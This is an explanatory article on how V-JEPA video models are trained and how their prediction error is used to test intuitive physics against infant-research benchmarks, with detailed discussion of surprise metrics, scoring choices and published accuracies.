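# Probing Joint-Embedding Video Models for Intuitive Physics and Object Knowledge

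## How joint-embedding video models work and which physical concepts are tested

Joint-embedding video models are neural networks that learn from unlabelled video by predicting the hidden parts of a clip. They predict vectors that summarise the hidden parts in a learned feature space, rather than the missing pixels. The best-known family is V-JEPA (video joint-embedding predictive architecture), from Meta's AI research group. Meta published the first V-JEPA in 2024, V-JEPA 2 in 2025 and V-JEPA 2.1 in 2026.

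Psychologists use the term "intuitive physics" for what people expect of everyday objects without thinking about it. For example, people expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to still exist, to come out at the other end, and not to go through the wall. V-JEPA trains without labels, and no one programs these expectations into it. Researchers test whether it learns them anyway, partly because a model that can predict how objects behave might also help a robot decide how to act. Many of the tests copy experiments on babies.

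### One clip through V-JEPA

In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) trained the first V-JEPA on about 2 million public videos. Each training clip has 16 frames spread over about three seconds, and in the standard version each frame is 224 by 224 pixels. The model cuts the clip into tubelets, which are blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that run through two consecutive frames. This gives a grid of 14 by 14 by 8, or 1,568 tubelets. The model then represents each tubelet as a vector, called a token.

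The training program picks rectangles at random and hides the same ones in every frame. Some masks combine eight smaller rectangles and others combine two large ones, and on average they hide about 90% of the clip. Hiding a region for the whole clip makes the task harder, because nearby frames are similar and the model could otherwise copy a missing patch from an earlier frame. Part of every frame stays visible during training, and V-JEPA fills in the rest. It never has to continue a clip beyond the last visible frame, although the physics tests require it to.

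The encoder is a vision transformer, a network in which each token's representation can depend on all the other tokens. It receives only the roughly 150 visible tokens and turns each into a feature vector. The predictor, a narrower transformer, receives these vectors plus one placeholder for every hidden tubelet. Each placeholder contains the tubelet's position in space and time but not its content. The predictor outputs a predicted feature vector for each placeholder.

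A third network, the target encoder, supplies the right answers. It has the same shape as the encoder but processes the whole clip, so its vectors for the hidden positions also reflect their surroundings. Training shrinks the distance between guess and answer. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, write the loss of the earlier V-JEPA models as

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big\|\,P_\phi\big(E_\theta(x),\Delta\big)_i-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)_i\big)\big\|_1
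$$

Here $y$ is the full clip and $x$ is the same clip without the masked tubelets. $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $|M|$ is its size, and $i$ indexes its members. $E_\theta$ is the encoder with weights $\theta$, $P_\phi$ is the predictor with weights $\phi$, and $\Delta$ is the set of placeholders. $E_{\bar\theta}$ is the target encoder, which has its own weights $\bar\theta$. $\|\cdot\|_1$ denotes the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two vectors. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds its contents fixed during optimisation, so the optimiser updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ but not $\bar\theta$.

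The target encoder changes in another way. After each training step $t$, its weights move slightly toward the encoder's:

$$
\bar\theta_{t+1}=\alpha\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t
$$

The target encoder's weights are an exponential moving average of the encoder's past weights. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the target encoder follows the encoder. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) retrained several V-JEPA models to study their understanding of physics, raising $\alpha$ from 0.998 to 1 during training. At 0.998, the target encoder closes 0.2% of the gap between its weights and the encoder's at each step.

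The stop-gradient and the moving average are there to prevent collapse. If a single encoder computed both sides of the comparison and training could adjust both, the easiest way to minimize the loss would be to output the same vector for every video. The predictor would learn that vector and the loss would drop to zero, but the features would be worthless. The stop-gradient keeps training from directly moving the target features toward the prediction. For the moving average, Bardes and colleagues adapt a theoretical argument from earlier work on images. Under an L1 loss, the best possible predictor outputs the median of the target features given the visible ones. The remaining loss measures how widely the targets scatter around that median, and the encoder can reduce the scatter only by keeping more information about the clip. The argument requires the predictor to stay close to optimal,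 and they hypothesize that a slow-moving target allows this.

A constant output would still bring the modified loss to zero, so these measures make collapse less likely but do not rule it out. Garrido and colleagues note that partial collapse can occur if the learning rate gets too small late in training, so they cut the schedule short. Another remedy replaces the moving average with a frozen encoder. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained a target encoder to predict pixels, froze it, and then trained a second network to learn from it. The second network matched or outperformed the best existing models on standard video benchmarks.

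### Why predict features

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of grass blowing in the wind to explain the method's aim, which is to learn features that cover the predictable parts of a scene and leave out the rest. If a ball rolls across the field, its path is predictable but the position of each blade of grass is not. A model that has to output pixels is penalized for every blade it gets wrong, while a model that has to output features is penalized only for errors in what the target features contain, which need not include the blades.

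Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, explains why the learned features should retain useful content. If the visible region shows the hood of a car, the predictor can correctly predict the features of the hidden wheels only if the hood's features already encode that the object is a car. Litman also describes a pressure on the target encoder to leave out random texture, which would be impossible to predict from context. With a stop-gradient in place, that pressure can act only indirectly, through the weights that the target encoder inherits.

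Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA design in a 2022 position paper, makes a much broader case for it. By Litman's account, LeCun argues that text is a compressed record of human knowledge, so a model that predicts the next word learns how people communicate rather than how the physical world behaves. He argues that predicting what comes into view requires a grasp of persistence, occlusion and motion, and that predicting it in pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. LeCun presents JEPA as the foundation for world models, which learn how an environment changes and can plan in feature space. Tests of intuitive physics bear on only part of this research programme.

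The main alternative, VideoMAE, also masks tubelets, but it predicts the normalised pixel values of each hidden tubelet. Video diffusion models generate footage by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Many do this in a compressed code, which must still decode into complete frames, including details such as grass.

Bardes and colleagues trained the same network on the same videos to predict either features or pixels, then compared the accuracy of a small classifier trained on its frozen features. Predicting features gave higher accuracy on Kinetics-400, which tests recognition of human activities (73.7% vs. 68.6%), and on ImageNet, which tests object recognition in photographs (74.8% vs. 73.3%). The scores were nearly equal (66.2% vs. 66.0%) on Something-Something-v2, the benchmark closest to physics, where classes differ more in motion than in appearance. Garrido and colleagues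 report a far larger gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 on intuitive physics, but those two models were also trained on different videos, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap.

If the target features leave out an object's colour, a change of colour cannot raise the prediction error. V-JEPA also makes only one prediction for each hidden tubelet, so a ball that might go left or right will sometimes produce a large error even when its motion is physically possible. LeCun's general scheme includes an extra input for unknown factors, which lets a model represent several possible outcomes, but V-JEPA uses that input only for the positions of the hidden tubelets. In Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston says the model lacks "a proper encoding of uncertainty".

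The later versions keep this basic design. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and the model from 300 million to over 1 billion parameters. They trained for longer and finished on longer clips at higher resolution. They also built V-JEPA 2-AC, an action-conditioned predictor for robots, on top of this model. V-JEPA 2.1 applies the loss to visible tokens as well as hidden ones and at several encoder layers, uses separate tokenizers for images and videos, and grows to 2 billion parameters.

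### The physical concepts

Garrido and colleagues list the concepts that the main benchmarks cover. The table gives each principle with a scene that breaks it.

| Concept | Principle | A scene that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Objects do not appear from nowhere or vanish, and they go on existing out of sight | A ball rolls behind a screen; the screen drops and the ball is gone |
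| Continuity | Objects move along an unbroken path through space and time | A ball goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap |
| Solidity | Two solid objects cannot overlap or pass through each other | A falling ball ends up underneath a solid shelf |
| Shape constancy | Objects do not change shape on their own | A cube slides behind a screen and a cone slides out |
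| Colour constancy | Objects do not change colour on their own | A red ball turns blue in mid-roll |
| Gravity | Objects fall when nothing holds them up | A hand lets go of a ball and the ball hangs in the air |
| Support | An object is stable on a platform and falls once it is off it | A finger pushes a box off a table and the box stays level |
| Inertia | Lifeless objects do not change their motion on their own | A ball rolling over an empty floor makes a sharp turn |
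| Collision | An object moves when a similar moving object hits it | A ball strikes another ball, which does not budge |

These concepts overlap. Tests of gravity and support differ mostly in how the experimenter stages the scene. Solidity behind a screen is hard to tell from continuity, since a ball that turns up on the far side of a wall could have passed through the wall or jumped past it. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the "continuity" videos of one benchmark, InfLevel-lab, as object permanence because the staging was closer to how that term is used in other benchmarks. A "continuity" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scenes it covers.

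### The infant experiments behind the tests

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack object permanence until about nine months of age, because younger infants do not lift a cloth to get the toy underneath. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) suspected that younger infants fail this task because it takes two coordinated actions, and infants of that age struggle with any such sequence. The researchers therefore measured infants' looking, which does not require them to retrieve anything.

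Their apparatus was a wooden screen that lay flat on a small stage and could swing through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Twenty-one infants, on average a little over five months old, watched it swing back and forth with nothing behind it until their looking time had fallen by half. Then the experimenters stood a bright yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees where it touched the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, and when it returned, the box was still standing there intact. A one-way mirror and a second stage without a box created the illusion.

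The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. A preference for novelty should have made them look longer at the possible event, because the impossible one repeated the full swing they had already tired of. But they might still have found a full swing more interesting to watch than a partial one. To check, Baillargeon and colleagues showed 22 other infants the same two movements with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. That group had no overall preference.

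The experiment tests object permanence and solidity together. An infant has reason to find the screen's full swing odd only if they remember the box and expect it to block the screen. Surprise is therefore evidence for both principles, but a lack of surprise doesn't show which one is missing. The same ambiguity arises when a video model fails on this kind of scene.

*Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) extended the approach to other principles. In one of its studies, as described in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (Hood and colleagues), four-month-olds saw an object fall behind a screen that partly hid a solid shelf. When the screen was removed, the infants looked longer if the object was on the floor below the shelf than if it was on the shelf. Across their experiments, Spelke and colleagues found that early reasoning fits continuity and solidity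 but not gravity or inertia, which come later. *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* (Kim and Spelke, 1992) found that seven-month-olds, but not five-month-olds, looked longer when a ball sped up while rolling up a slope or slowed down while rolling down one. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) found only weak sensitivity to inertia even at eight to ten months.

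Not everyone accepts this interpretation of the looking times. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, repeated the drawbridge experiment with 36 infants. They varied which event the infants got used to, then tested every infant on the same set of events. They concluded that a mix of preferences for the novel and the familiar explained the looking times, without assuming that infants knew anything about hidden boxes. Much the same dispute applies to video models, because a model's error can also rise for reasons unrelated to physics.

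A second complication may matter more for robots. Hood and colleagues turned the solidity and support studies into search tasks, in which a child has to find the object instead of just looking at the outcome. Two-year-olds did not show in their searches the knowledge that much younger infants appear to show by looking, so whatever produces the longer looks does not automatically guide action.

The most influential explanation of the infant results is the core-knowledge hypothesis. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that the human mind starts out with a small number of separate systems, each for one kind of thing and built on a few principles. For objects, the principles are cohesion (an object moves as one connected whole), continuity (it travels on a connected, unobstructed path) and contact (objects do not affect each other at a distance). Continuity in this sense includes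 solidity. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that there are at least six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and that they are functional at birth.

V-JEPA has no built-in system for objects, and Garrido and colleagues take its results as a challenge to the idea that such knowledge must be hardwired. If the test results hold up, this is a reasonable claim about what a general learning method can extract from video. It doesn't settle how babies come to have the same knowledge. Spelke and Kinzler point to newborn infants and newly hatched chicks that show some of these abilities without any visual experience, and results from a network trained on years of footage can't account for that.

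### Prediction error and probes

Unlike infants, V-JEPA has no gaze to time, so researchers can instead use its prediction error, which requires no further training. They feed in the first frames of a video, let the predictor produce features for what comes next, and measure the distance to the features of the frames that actually follow. They call this distance surprise. As in the infant studies, they pair each impossible video with a possible one that is as similar as they can make it. The model gets the pair right if the impossible video produces more surprise.

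The other option is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the encoder's features as input. Researchers freeze the encoder, run labelled videos through it, and train the probe to predict the labels, such as whether a clip is physically possible or where an object is. If the probe succeeds on new videos, the information is decodable from the features. The simplest is a linear probe, a single layer that computes weighted sums of the features. An attentive probe is a small attention network that can select and combine tokens, so it can find information that a linear probe misses.

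Results depend heavily on the choice of probe and on the task. With an attentive probe, V-JEPA 2 reaches 77.3% on the motion classes of Something-Something-v2. Mur-Labadia and colleagues used a linear probe on the same family of features to label each region of a photograph. It scored 22.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct regions, and they concluded that local information is not easy to extract from V-JEPA 2. Applying the training loss to visible tokens as well raised the score to about 34.

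A probe on the encoder bypasses the predictor, so its success shows that the features contain the information but not whether the predictor uses it. Surprise depends on both networks, so a poor surprise score could mean that the encoder did not encode the relevant fact or that the predictor did not preserve it in its predictions.

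## How prediction error becomes a measure of surprise

The size of a model's prediction error on one video reveals little about its grasp of physics. A busy clip produces a large error even if nothing impossible happens, and a model that slightly misjudges a ball's speed can make a large error even if it correctly expects the ball to keep existing. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (Piloto et al., 2018) also points out that pixel error penalizes mistakes about large objects more than mistakes about small ones, although size has no special importance in the physical concepts. The paper adds that accurate predictions usually depend on several concepts at once, which makes it hard to attribute them to any one concept.

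Piloto and colleagues therefore adopted the matched-pair method from infant research, which psychologists call violation of expectation. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) credits them with proposing the method for neural networks.

### The first tests on neural networks

Piloto and colleagues rendered short videos for five concepts: persistence, unchanging features, continuity, solidity and containment (an object in a box moves with the box). The persistence videos adapt the drawbridge experiment. A plank falls on a cube. In the possible version it ends up propped on the cube, and in the impossible version it ends up flat on the floor. A second pair shows the same plank falling in an empty scene. In the possible version it ends up flat, and in the impossible version it ends up propped on an object that has appeared from nowhere. A network that had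 a higher error for every flat plank would get one pair right and the other wrong.

Their network had a memory but no built-in notion of an object. It computed a probability distribution over a set of internal variables before each frame and revised it afterward. They measured surprise as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Earlier research on human gaze had found that this quantity predicts how long people look. They trained a separate network for each concept on possible videos only, then tested it on 8,000 new pairs. Average surprise was higher for the impossible videos in all five cases, though individual pairs varied widely. When they trained one network on the five concepts together, the effect held for every concept except containment.

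At about the same time, *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018; the year in the title refers to a revised release) introduced the IntPhys benchmark, on which researchers later tested V-JEPA. Its videos come in sets of four. In a permanence set, the scene starts with one or two objects, a screen rises and hides them, and the scene ends with one or two objects. Keeping the number the same gives two possible videos, and changing it gives two impossible ones. The impossible videos contain the same frames as the possible ones, pixel for pixel, in different combinations. Each set contains four possible-impossible pairs. A model that scored each frame separately and added up the scores would always get two pairs right and two wrong. To beat 50%, a model has to relate the end of a video to its beginning.

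Riochet and colleagues measure error in two ways. The relative error rate compares videos only within each set of four. The absolute error rate pools all the sets and equals the chance that a randomly drawn impossible video gets a higher plausibility score than a randomly drawn possible one.

Riochet and colleagues trained two baseline networks to predict a simplified map of each future frame that marked background, screens and objects, because predicting pixels had failed to give convincing motion. When the number of objects changed in plain view, the better network had a relative error rate of 9%. When it changed behind a screen, the rate was 49%, about chance. The networks were predicting only five frames ahead, usually less than the time an object spent hidden, but predicting 35 frames ahead still gave a rate of 52%. The absolute error rate was higher even in plain view, at 33%, because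 some scenes are harder to predict than others. Riochet and colleagues compare their method to a unit test in software. The method can detect whether a system has a concept but does not measure how well the system can use it.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) briefly describes two later models that start from objects. ADEPT (Smith et al., 2019) is built to maintain a probabilistic state for each object through occlusion. PLATO (Piloto et al., 2022) learns its expectations from object-centric inputs, meaning data already divided into objects. These designs can show what a system learns about physics once it has objects to work with, but not whether a network could learn from raw video that the world contains objects. V-JEPA offers a way to test the latter.

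### Computing surprise for V-JEPA

V-JEPA has no before-and-after distributions to compare, so its prediction error serves as the surprise. Garrido and colleagues compute it in six steps:

1. Sample the video at a chosen frame rate and take a window of consecutive frames, usually 16. The first $C$ frames are the context and the other $M$ are the future.
2. Run the encoder on the context frames alone.
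3. Give the predictor the resulting tokens, plus placeholders for the future frames, and let it predict their features.
4. Run the target encoder on the whole window and keep only the tokens of the future frames.
5. Take the L1 distance between the predicted and the actual features. This is the surprise for that window.
6. Move the window forward by two frames and repeat until the end of the video, then combine the window scores into one number.

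In the notation of the training loss, the surprise for the window that starts at frame $t$ is

$$
S_t=\big\|\,P_\phi\big(E_\theta(V_{t:t+C}),\Delta\big)-E_{\bar\theta}\big(V_{t:t+C+M}\big)_{\text{future}}\big\|_1
$$

where $V_{a:b}$ stands for the frames from $a$ up to but not including $b$, and the subscript "future" means that only the tokens of the last $M$ frames count. With $N$ windows, the score for the whole video is either the mean or the maximum:

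$$
S_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t S_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad S_{\text{max}}=\max_t S_t
$$

With two context frames, the encoder receives 196 tubelets and the predictor fills in the other 1,372. At 7.5 frames per second, the rate Garrido and colleagues use for IntPhys, the model predicts almost two seconds of video from about a quarter of a second.

The test hides 87.5% of the window, about as much as V-JEPA's training masks do. But it hides whole frames at the end, and V-JEPA never trained on purely causal prediction. To check whether this mismatch hurts performance, Garrido and colleagues trained a version whose masks also covered the last quarter of each clip. It did slightly worse on IntPhys than the standard version.

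*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind surprise scores: if a model's predictions capture real physical principles, plausible videos should give lower surprise than implausible ones. Researchers then infer the reverse, that lower surprise on plausible videos means the model has captured the principle. This inference is less reliable when the videos are poorly matched, because any other difference between them could also change the prediction error.

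### Mean or maximum

The choice between the mean and the maximum can reverse a result. Take three invented clips with four windows each:

| Invented clip | Window scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, possible | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Quiet, impossible | 0.20, 0.22, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Quiet, possible (matched twin) | 0.20, 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

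The two quiet clips differ only in the third window, where something impossible happens in one of them. The impossible clip has a mean score of 0.28 and the other quiet clip 0.21, so the mean ranks this matched pair correctly. But the busy clip has a mean of 0.42 because its many moving objects are hard to predict throughout, so ranking unrelated clips by the mean would wrongly identify it as the impossible one. Ranking by the maximum correctly puts the impossible clip, at 0.50, above the busy clip, at 0.44.

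In this example the maximum also gets the matched pair right, but it can fail on other pairs. If a second ball rolls into both quiet clips early on and raises the error in the first window of each to 0.55, both clips have a maximum of 0.55 and the violation doesn't affect the score. The mean is still higher for the impossible clip, because anything the two clips share adds the same amount to both.

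V-JEPA's results on the IntPhys test set follow this pattern. Garrido and colleagues scored their largest model with both rules, and the table gives its error rates in percent. The single-clip figures are absolute error rates. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Concept | Pairs, mean | Pairs, maximum | Single clips, mean | Single clips, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3 | 4.4 | 38.3 | 19.2 |
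| Shape constancy | 0.0 | 4.4 | 39.2 | 21.9 |
| Continuity | 0.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 29.7 |

The mean prediction error works almost perfectly on pairs but poorly on single clips. Using the maximum instead roughly halves the single-clip error rate for permanence and shape, but causes more mistakes on pairs. For continuity, nearly all of the added mistakes involve events behind a screen, where the pairwise error rate rises from 0.2% to 25.6%.

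Testing on single clips is more realistic because ordinary video does not come in matched pairs. It also shows differences between models that pairwise testing obscures. A smaller V-JEPA has an error rate of at most 3.1% on pairs using mean surprise, but 40% or more on single clips even using maximum surprise. A model with pairwise accuracy near 100% may therefore still fail to detect an impossible event in ordinary footage.

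### Choosing the settings

The frame rate and the number of frames determine how much time a window covers. Sixteen frames last 2.1 seconds at 7.5 frames per second and 3.2 seconds at 5. A longer window can cover more of the time an object is hidden behind a screen, but at a low frame rate fast motion turns into jumps. Garrido and colleagues tried 30 combinations of three frame rates, two window sizes and five context lengths on each benchmark. They settled on 16 frames at 7.5 per second for IntPhys, 16 frames at 5 per second for GRASP (a set of simulated videos that covers more concepts), and 32 frames at 6 per second for InfLevel-lab.

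The context length sets how far back the model's input goes and how far ahead it has to predict. Short contexts usually worked best. Garrido and colleagues hypothesize that predicting far ahead may be easier for the model than retrieving information from early in the context. For example, if a ball is in view now, a long prediction may still include it, but if the ball was visible only at the start of a long context, the model may leave it out.

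There is also a way to avoid choosing a context length. For each starting frame, the researcher computes the surprise with every context length and keeps the smallest value:

$$
S_t^{\min}=\min_{C}\,S_t(C)
$$

For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues take the minimum error across context lengths, which is meant to filter out events that are possible but unpredictable. When an object enters the scene, a context that ends before the entry gives a large error, while a longer one that includes the entry gives a small error, and the minimum keeps the small one. However, the longest context was 10 of the 16 frames in a window, so if the object enters during the last six, no context includes it and the error stays high. Taking the minimum can also remove part of the response to a real violation once a longer context includes the violation.

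For the other benchmarks, Garrido and colleagues report each model's accuracy on each property at the context length that gave the highest accuracy. This inflates scores, because they choose the context length on the same videos they use to compute the result. A model that guesses at random on 100 pairs and gets five independent tries will average about 56% on its best try. They call their results "zero-shot", meaning that the network did not train on the task, but they still used the answers to choose the context length.

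They reply that they ran the same search for every method and compared each model with untrained networks with random weights. They add that GRASP and InfLevel-lab have no separate validation videos, and that scenes testing the same property are so alike that splitting them would leak information. They wanted to find out whether a model has the necessary information at all, so they looked for the best performance it could reach. When they used a two-frame context for every property and benchmark, V-JEPA lost only a little accuracy.

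The reply is more convincing for IntPhys than for GRASP. Untrained networks average between 51% and 52% on the IntPhys properties, so the test procedure raises their accuracy barely above chance. IntPhys also has a private test set with 3,600 videos per property, and V-JEPA's results hold up there. On GRASP, untrained networks reach between 54% and 58% on the properties where V-JEPA clearly beats them, and the context length changes accuracy more than on the other benchmarks. Comparing against untrained networks also cannot fully correct for picking the best context length, because doing so helps a trained model more if its accuracy varies more with context length than an untrained model's does.

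Choosing the settings on one set of videos and then applying them once to another would remove most of the doubt. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) did this in *IntPhys 2* for the held-out part of their harder benchmark, where V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, about a point below its best result on the main part.

### One model, several scores

Published IntPhys scores for V-JEPA 2 vary with these choices. The model comes in several sizes, labeled ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g from smaller to larger (ViT stands for vision transformer). Bordes and colleagues report 87.2% for ViT-H. They ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Xie and Alanwar fixed the context at two frames, averaged over windows, and got 84.2% for ViT-H. The difference between the two scores equals 11 of Xie and Alanwar's 360 pairs.

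They also scored the other two sizes, and tried two other rules on all three. The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent.

| Released V-JEPA 2 | Two context frames | Best single context length | Minimum over context lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 61.4 | 61.4 | 45.0 |
| ViT-H | 84.2 | 84.2 | 70.0 |
| ViT-g | 54.2 | 54.2 | 48.9 |

Under the two-frame rule, the largest model is barely above chance and the smallest is only slightly better, so the 87.2% applies to one size of V-JEPA 2 and not to the whole family. Xie and Alanwar have no explanation for the low scores. The first two columns are identical because two frames happened to be the best context length for all three models, so searching for the best context would not have inflated the scores here.

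The last column needs more caution. Xie and Alanwar's version of the minimum rule does not reproduce the published scores, which run from 87% to 98% for V-JEPA models. They varied only the context length, while Garrido and colleagues also searched over window sizes and frame rates, so the mismatch is not evidence that the published scores are wrong. The column does show that changing the rule, with the same weights and videos, can lower ViT-H's score by 14 points and ViT-L's to below chance.

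When Xie and Alanwar scored the same model on other machines with newer software, rounding differences changed its accuracy by up to 1.1 points. A gap of two or three points between papers is too small to rank two models unless the same code produced both scores.

### When the future leaks into the prediction

Step 2 of the procedure runs the encoder on the context frames alone. Some code instead runs the encoder on the whole window and then selects the tokens that belong to the context frames. The predictor receives the same number of tokens either way, but in the second case the context tokens already carry information about the later frames, because the encoder mixes information across tokens.

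Suppose a ball vanishes in frame 14 of a 16-frame window with 12 context frames. If the encoder processes only the first 12 frames, its output cannot reflect the disappearance. If it processes all 16, the features of frame 12 may already reflect an ending without a ball, and the predictor can use them to predict the empty scene. The impossible event then produces less surprise than it should. This leakage is more likely to understate a model's knowledge of physics than to overstate it, but the score no longer measures what the model predicts from the past.

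Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) measured the effect in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They used the V-JEPA 2 ViT-L implementation in Transformers, a library of model code. This implementation encodes the full window first. They tested one 16-frame window from each of 192 simulated videos, with 12 context frames and four target frames. They shifted the colours in only the four target frames, then split the resulting change in error into one part due to the target features and another due to the predictor's output. Since the context pixels had not changed, the predictor's part should have been exactly zero. Instead it was −0.0036, while the target features' part was +0.0029. The two nearly cancelled, so a sudden change of colour left the average error almost unchanged.

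In a separate experiment, Hristov and colleagues encoded only the first 12 frames of each clip, which rules out the leak. Garrido and colleagues' formula also rules it out, because its encoder term contains only the context frames. The target encoder still processes the whole window, but this is harmless because it lets the correct answers depend on the past without giving the predictor access to the future.

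## What V-JEPA's surprise shows about each physical concept

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues applied this procedure to three benchmarks and concluded that a model can come to understand intuitive physics just by predicting video in a learned feature space. V-JEPA averaged 98% accuracy on one benchmark and 62% on another. Much of the difference comes from which concepts each benchmark covers and how it stages them.

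### The three benchmarks

IntPhys shows simulated objects and screens and covers object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. For each concept, Riochet and colleagues built 18 scenarios by varying the number of objects (one to three), how they move, and whether the violation is visible or hidden behind a screen. In some scenes, the impossible video contains two violations that cancel out. For example, an object disappears and later returns, so only the middle of the video is wrong. Garrido and colleagues used the public videos, 120 per concept.

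Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023) simulated a wider range of events in *GRASP*. They adapted 16 tests from infant research, covering eight concepts, and made 128 possible and 128 impossible videos for each test. In one test, a ball rolls behind a screen toward a barrier, and in the impossible version it ends up on the far side of the barrier. The test counts toward both solidity and continuity because the screen hides which of the two the ball violated. They designed GRASP for language models that take one video at a time and answer yes or no. Garrido and colleagues found that, as a result, its pairs of possible and impossible videos are less well controlled.

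The third benchmark, InfLevel-lab, consists of real videos from an infant research laboratory. *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (Weihs, Yuile and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to test continuity, solidity and gravity. Ten earlier video networks scored at or near chance on all three. *Is AI smarter than an infant?* (Weihs and Kembhavi) describes a gravity scene in which a person shows the viewer a cup with either a solid bottom or a hole, then drops a pen into it. The pen can fall through only if the cup has a hole. The drop doesn't reveal which cup it is, so the viewer has to remember the earlier view. The solidity scenes work the same way, with a cover whose back may be cut away. The continuity scenes don't need to show the cover beforehand, because an object just appears or disappears under it. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the continuity scenes as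 object permanence.

### Average scores and the rival models

The flagship V-JEPA, a ViT-H trained on the original 2 million videos, had a pairwise accuracy of 98% on IntPhys (95% confidence interval 95% to 99%), 66% on GRASP (64% to 68%) and 62% on InfLevel-lab (60% to 63%). Garrido and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the results of one trained network, so a second training run could produce accuracies outside them.

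The difference in surprise behind these accuracies is small. On the IntPhys permanence videos, mean surprise was about 0.56 for possible videos and 0.57 for impossible ones, and the average gap within a pair was 0.0078, or about 1.4% of the score. This gap is smaller than the standard deviation among different videos of the same kind (0.012 to 0.016), but it is usable because the videos in each pair are closely matched.

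Garrido and colleagues ran the same test on VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and measured its surprise as the error in those predictions. They also tested two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks on all three benchmarks, while the other three models scored only slightly above them.

The comparison with the language models is uneven. The researchers measure V-JEPA's prediction error and compare the videos themselves, so V-JEPA never has to give an answer. Qwen2-VL and Gemini don't predict video, so they were instead shown both videos, told that exactly one breaks the laws of physics, and asked which one. A model could encode the violation and still fail to connect it to the question. For Qwen2-VL, the researchers could at least check the probabilities of the two answers. These were often close to 50% each, which suggests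 that the model had no clear preference for a badly worded reply to obscure.

Gemini did not choose between the two videos in about 10% to 15% of cases, for example answering that both were plausible, and Garrido and colleagues counted these cases as errors. A model that failed to choose this often and guessed the rest of the time would score about 43% to 45%, so 50% is too high a baseline for Gemini. The language models also received fewer frames on InfLevel-lab, with 1 per second for Gemini and 1.5 for Qwen2-VL, compared with 6 for V-JEPA.

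Slightly newer language models did not do much better. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested three families of open models on GRASP and found most of them at or below chance, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached 53.7%. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

The result for pixel prediction has held up less well. *Back to the Features* (2025) ran the three benchmarks on COSMOS, a video generator with 4 billion parameters. COSMOS predicts tokens in a compressed code that a decoder turns back into pixels. Its surprise is measured by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the tokens that followed. COSMOS scored 99.5% on IntPhys. The V-JEPA ViT-H scored 89.4% in the same study, below the 98% that Garrido and colleagues report for their ViT-H. V-JEPA still scored higher than COSMOS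 on GRASP (73.0% vs. 60.1%) and InfLevel-lab (59.9% vs. 44.8%).

COSMOS's score shows that a model built to generate pixels can do almost perfectly on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that their results do not mean that pixel predictors or language models cannot learn intuitive physics. The score does not isolate the effect of the prediction target, because COSMOS is far larger than VideoMAEv2 and learned from 100 million curated videos.

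### Results by concept

Garrido and colleagues used a smaller V-JEPA, a ViT-L, for the breakdown by concept. They trained five copies on HowTo100M, a collection of tutorial videos, and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The table gives the mean pairwise accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

| Benchmark | Concept | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
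| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 (7.6) | 51.4 (1.0) |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 (6.2) | 51.2 (1.2) |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 (7.8) | 51.7 (1.2) |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 (3.0) | 58.4 (10.5) |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 (2.4) | 55.3 (4.3) |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 (7.8) | 54.1 (5.9) |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 (6.1) | 55.0 (5.0) |
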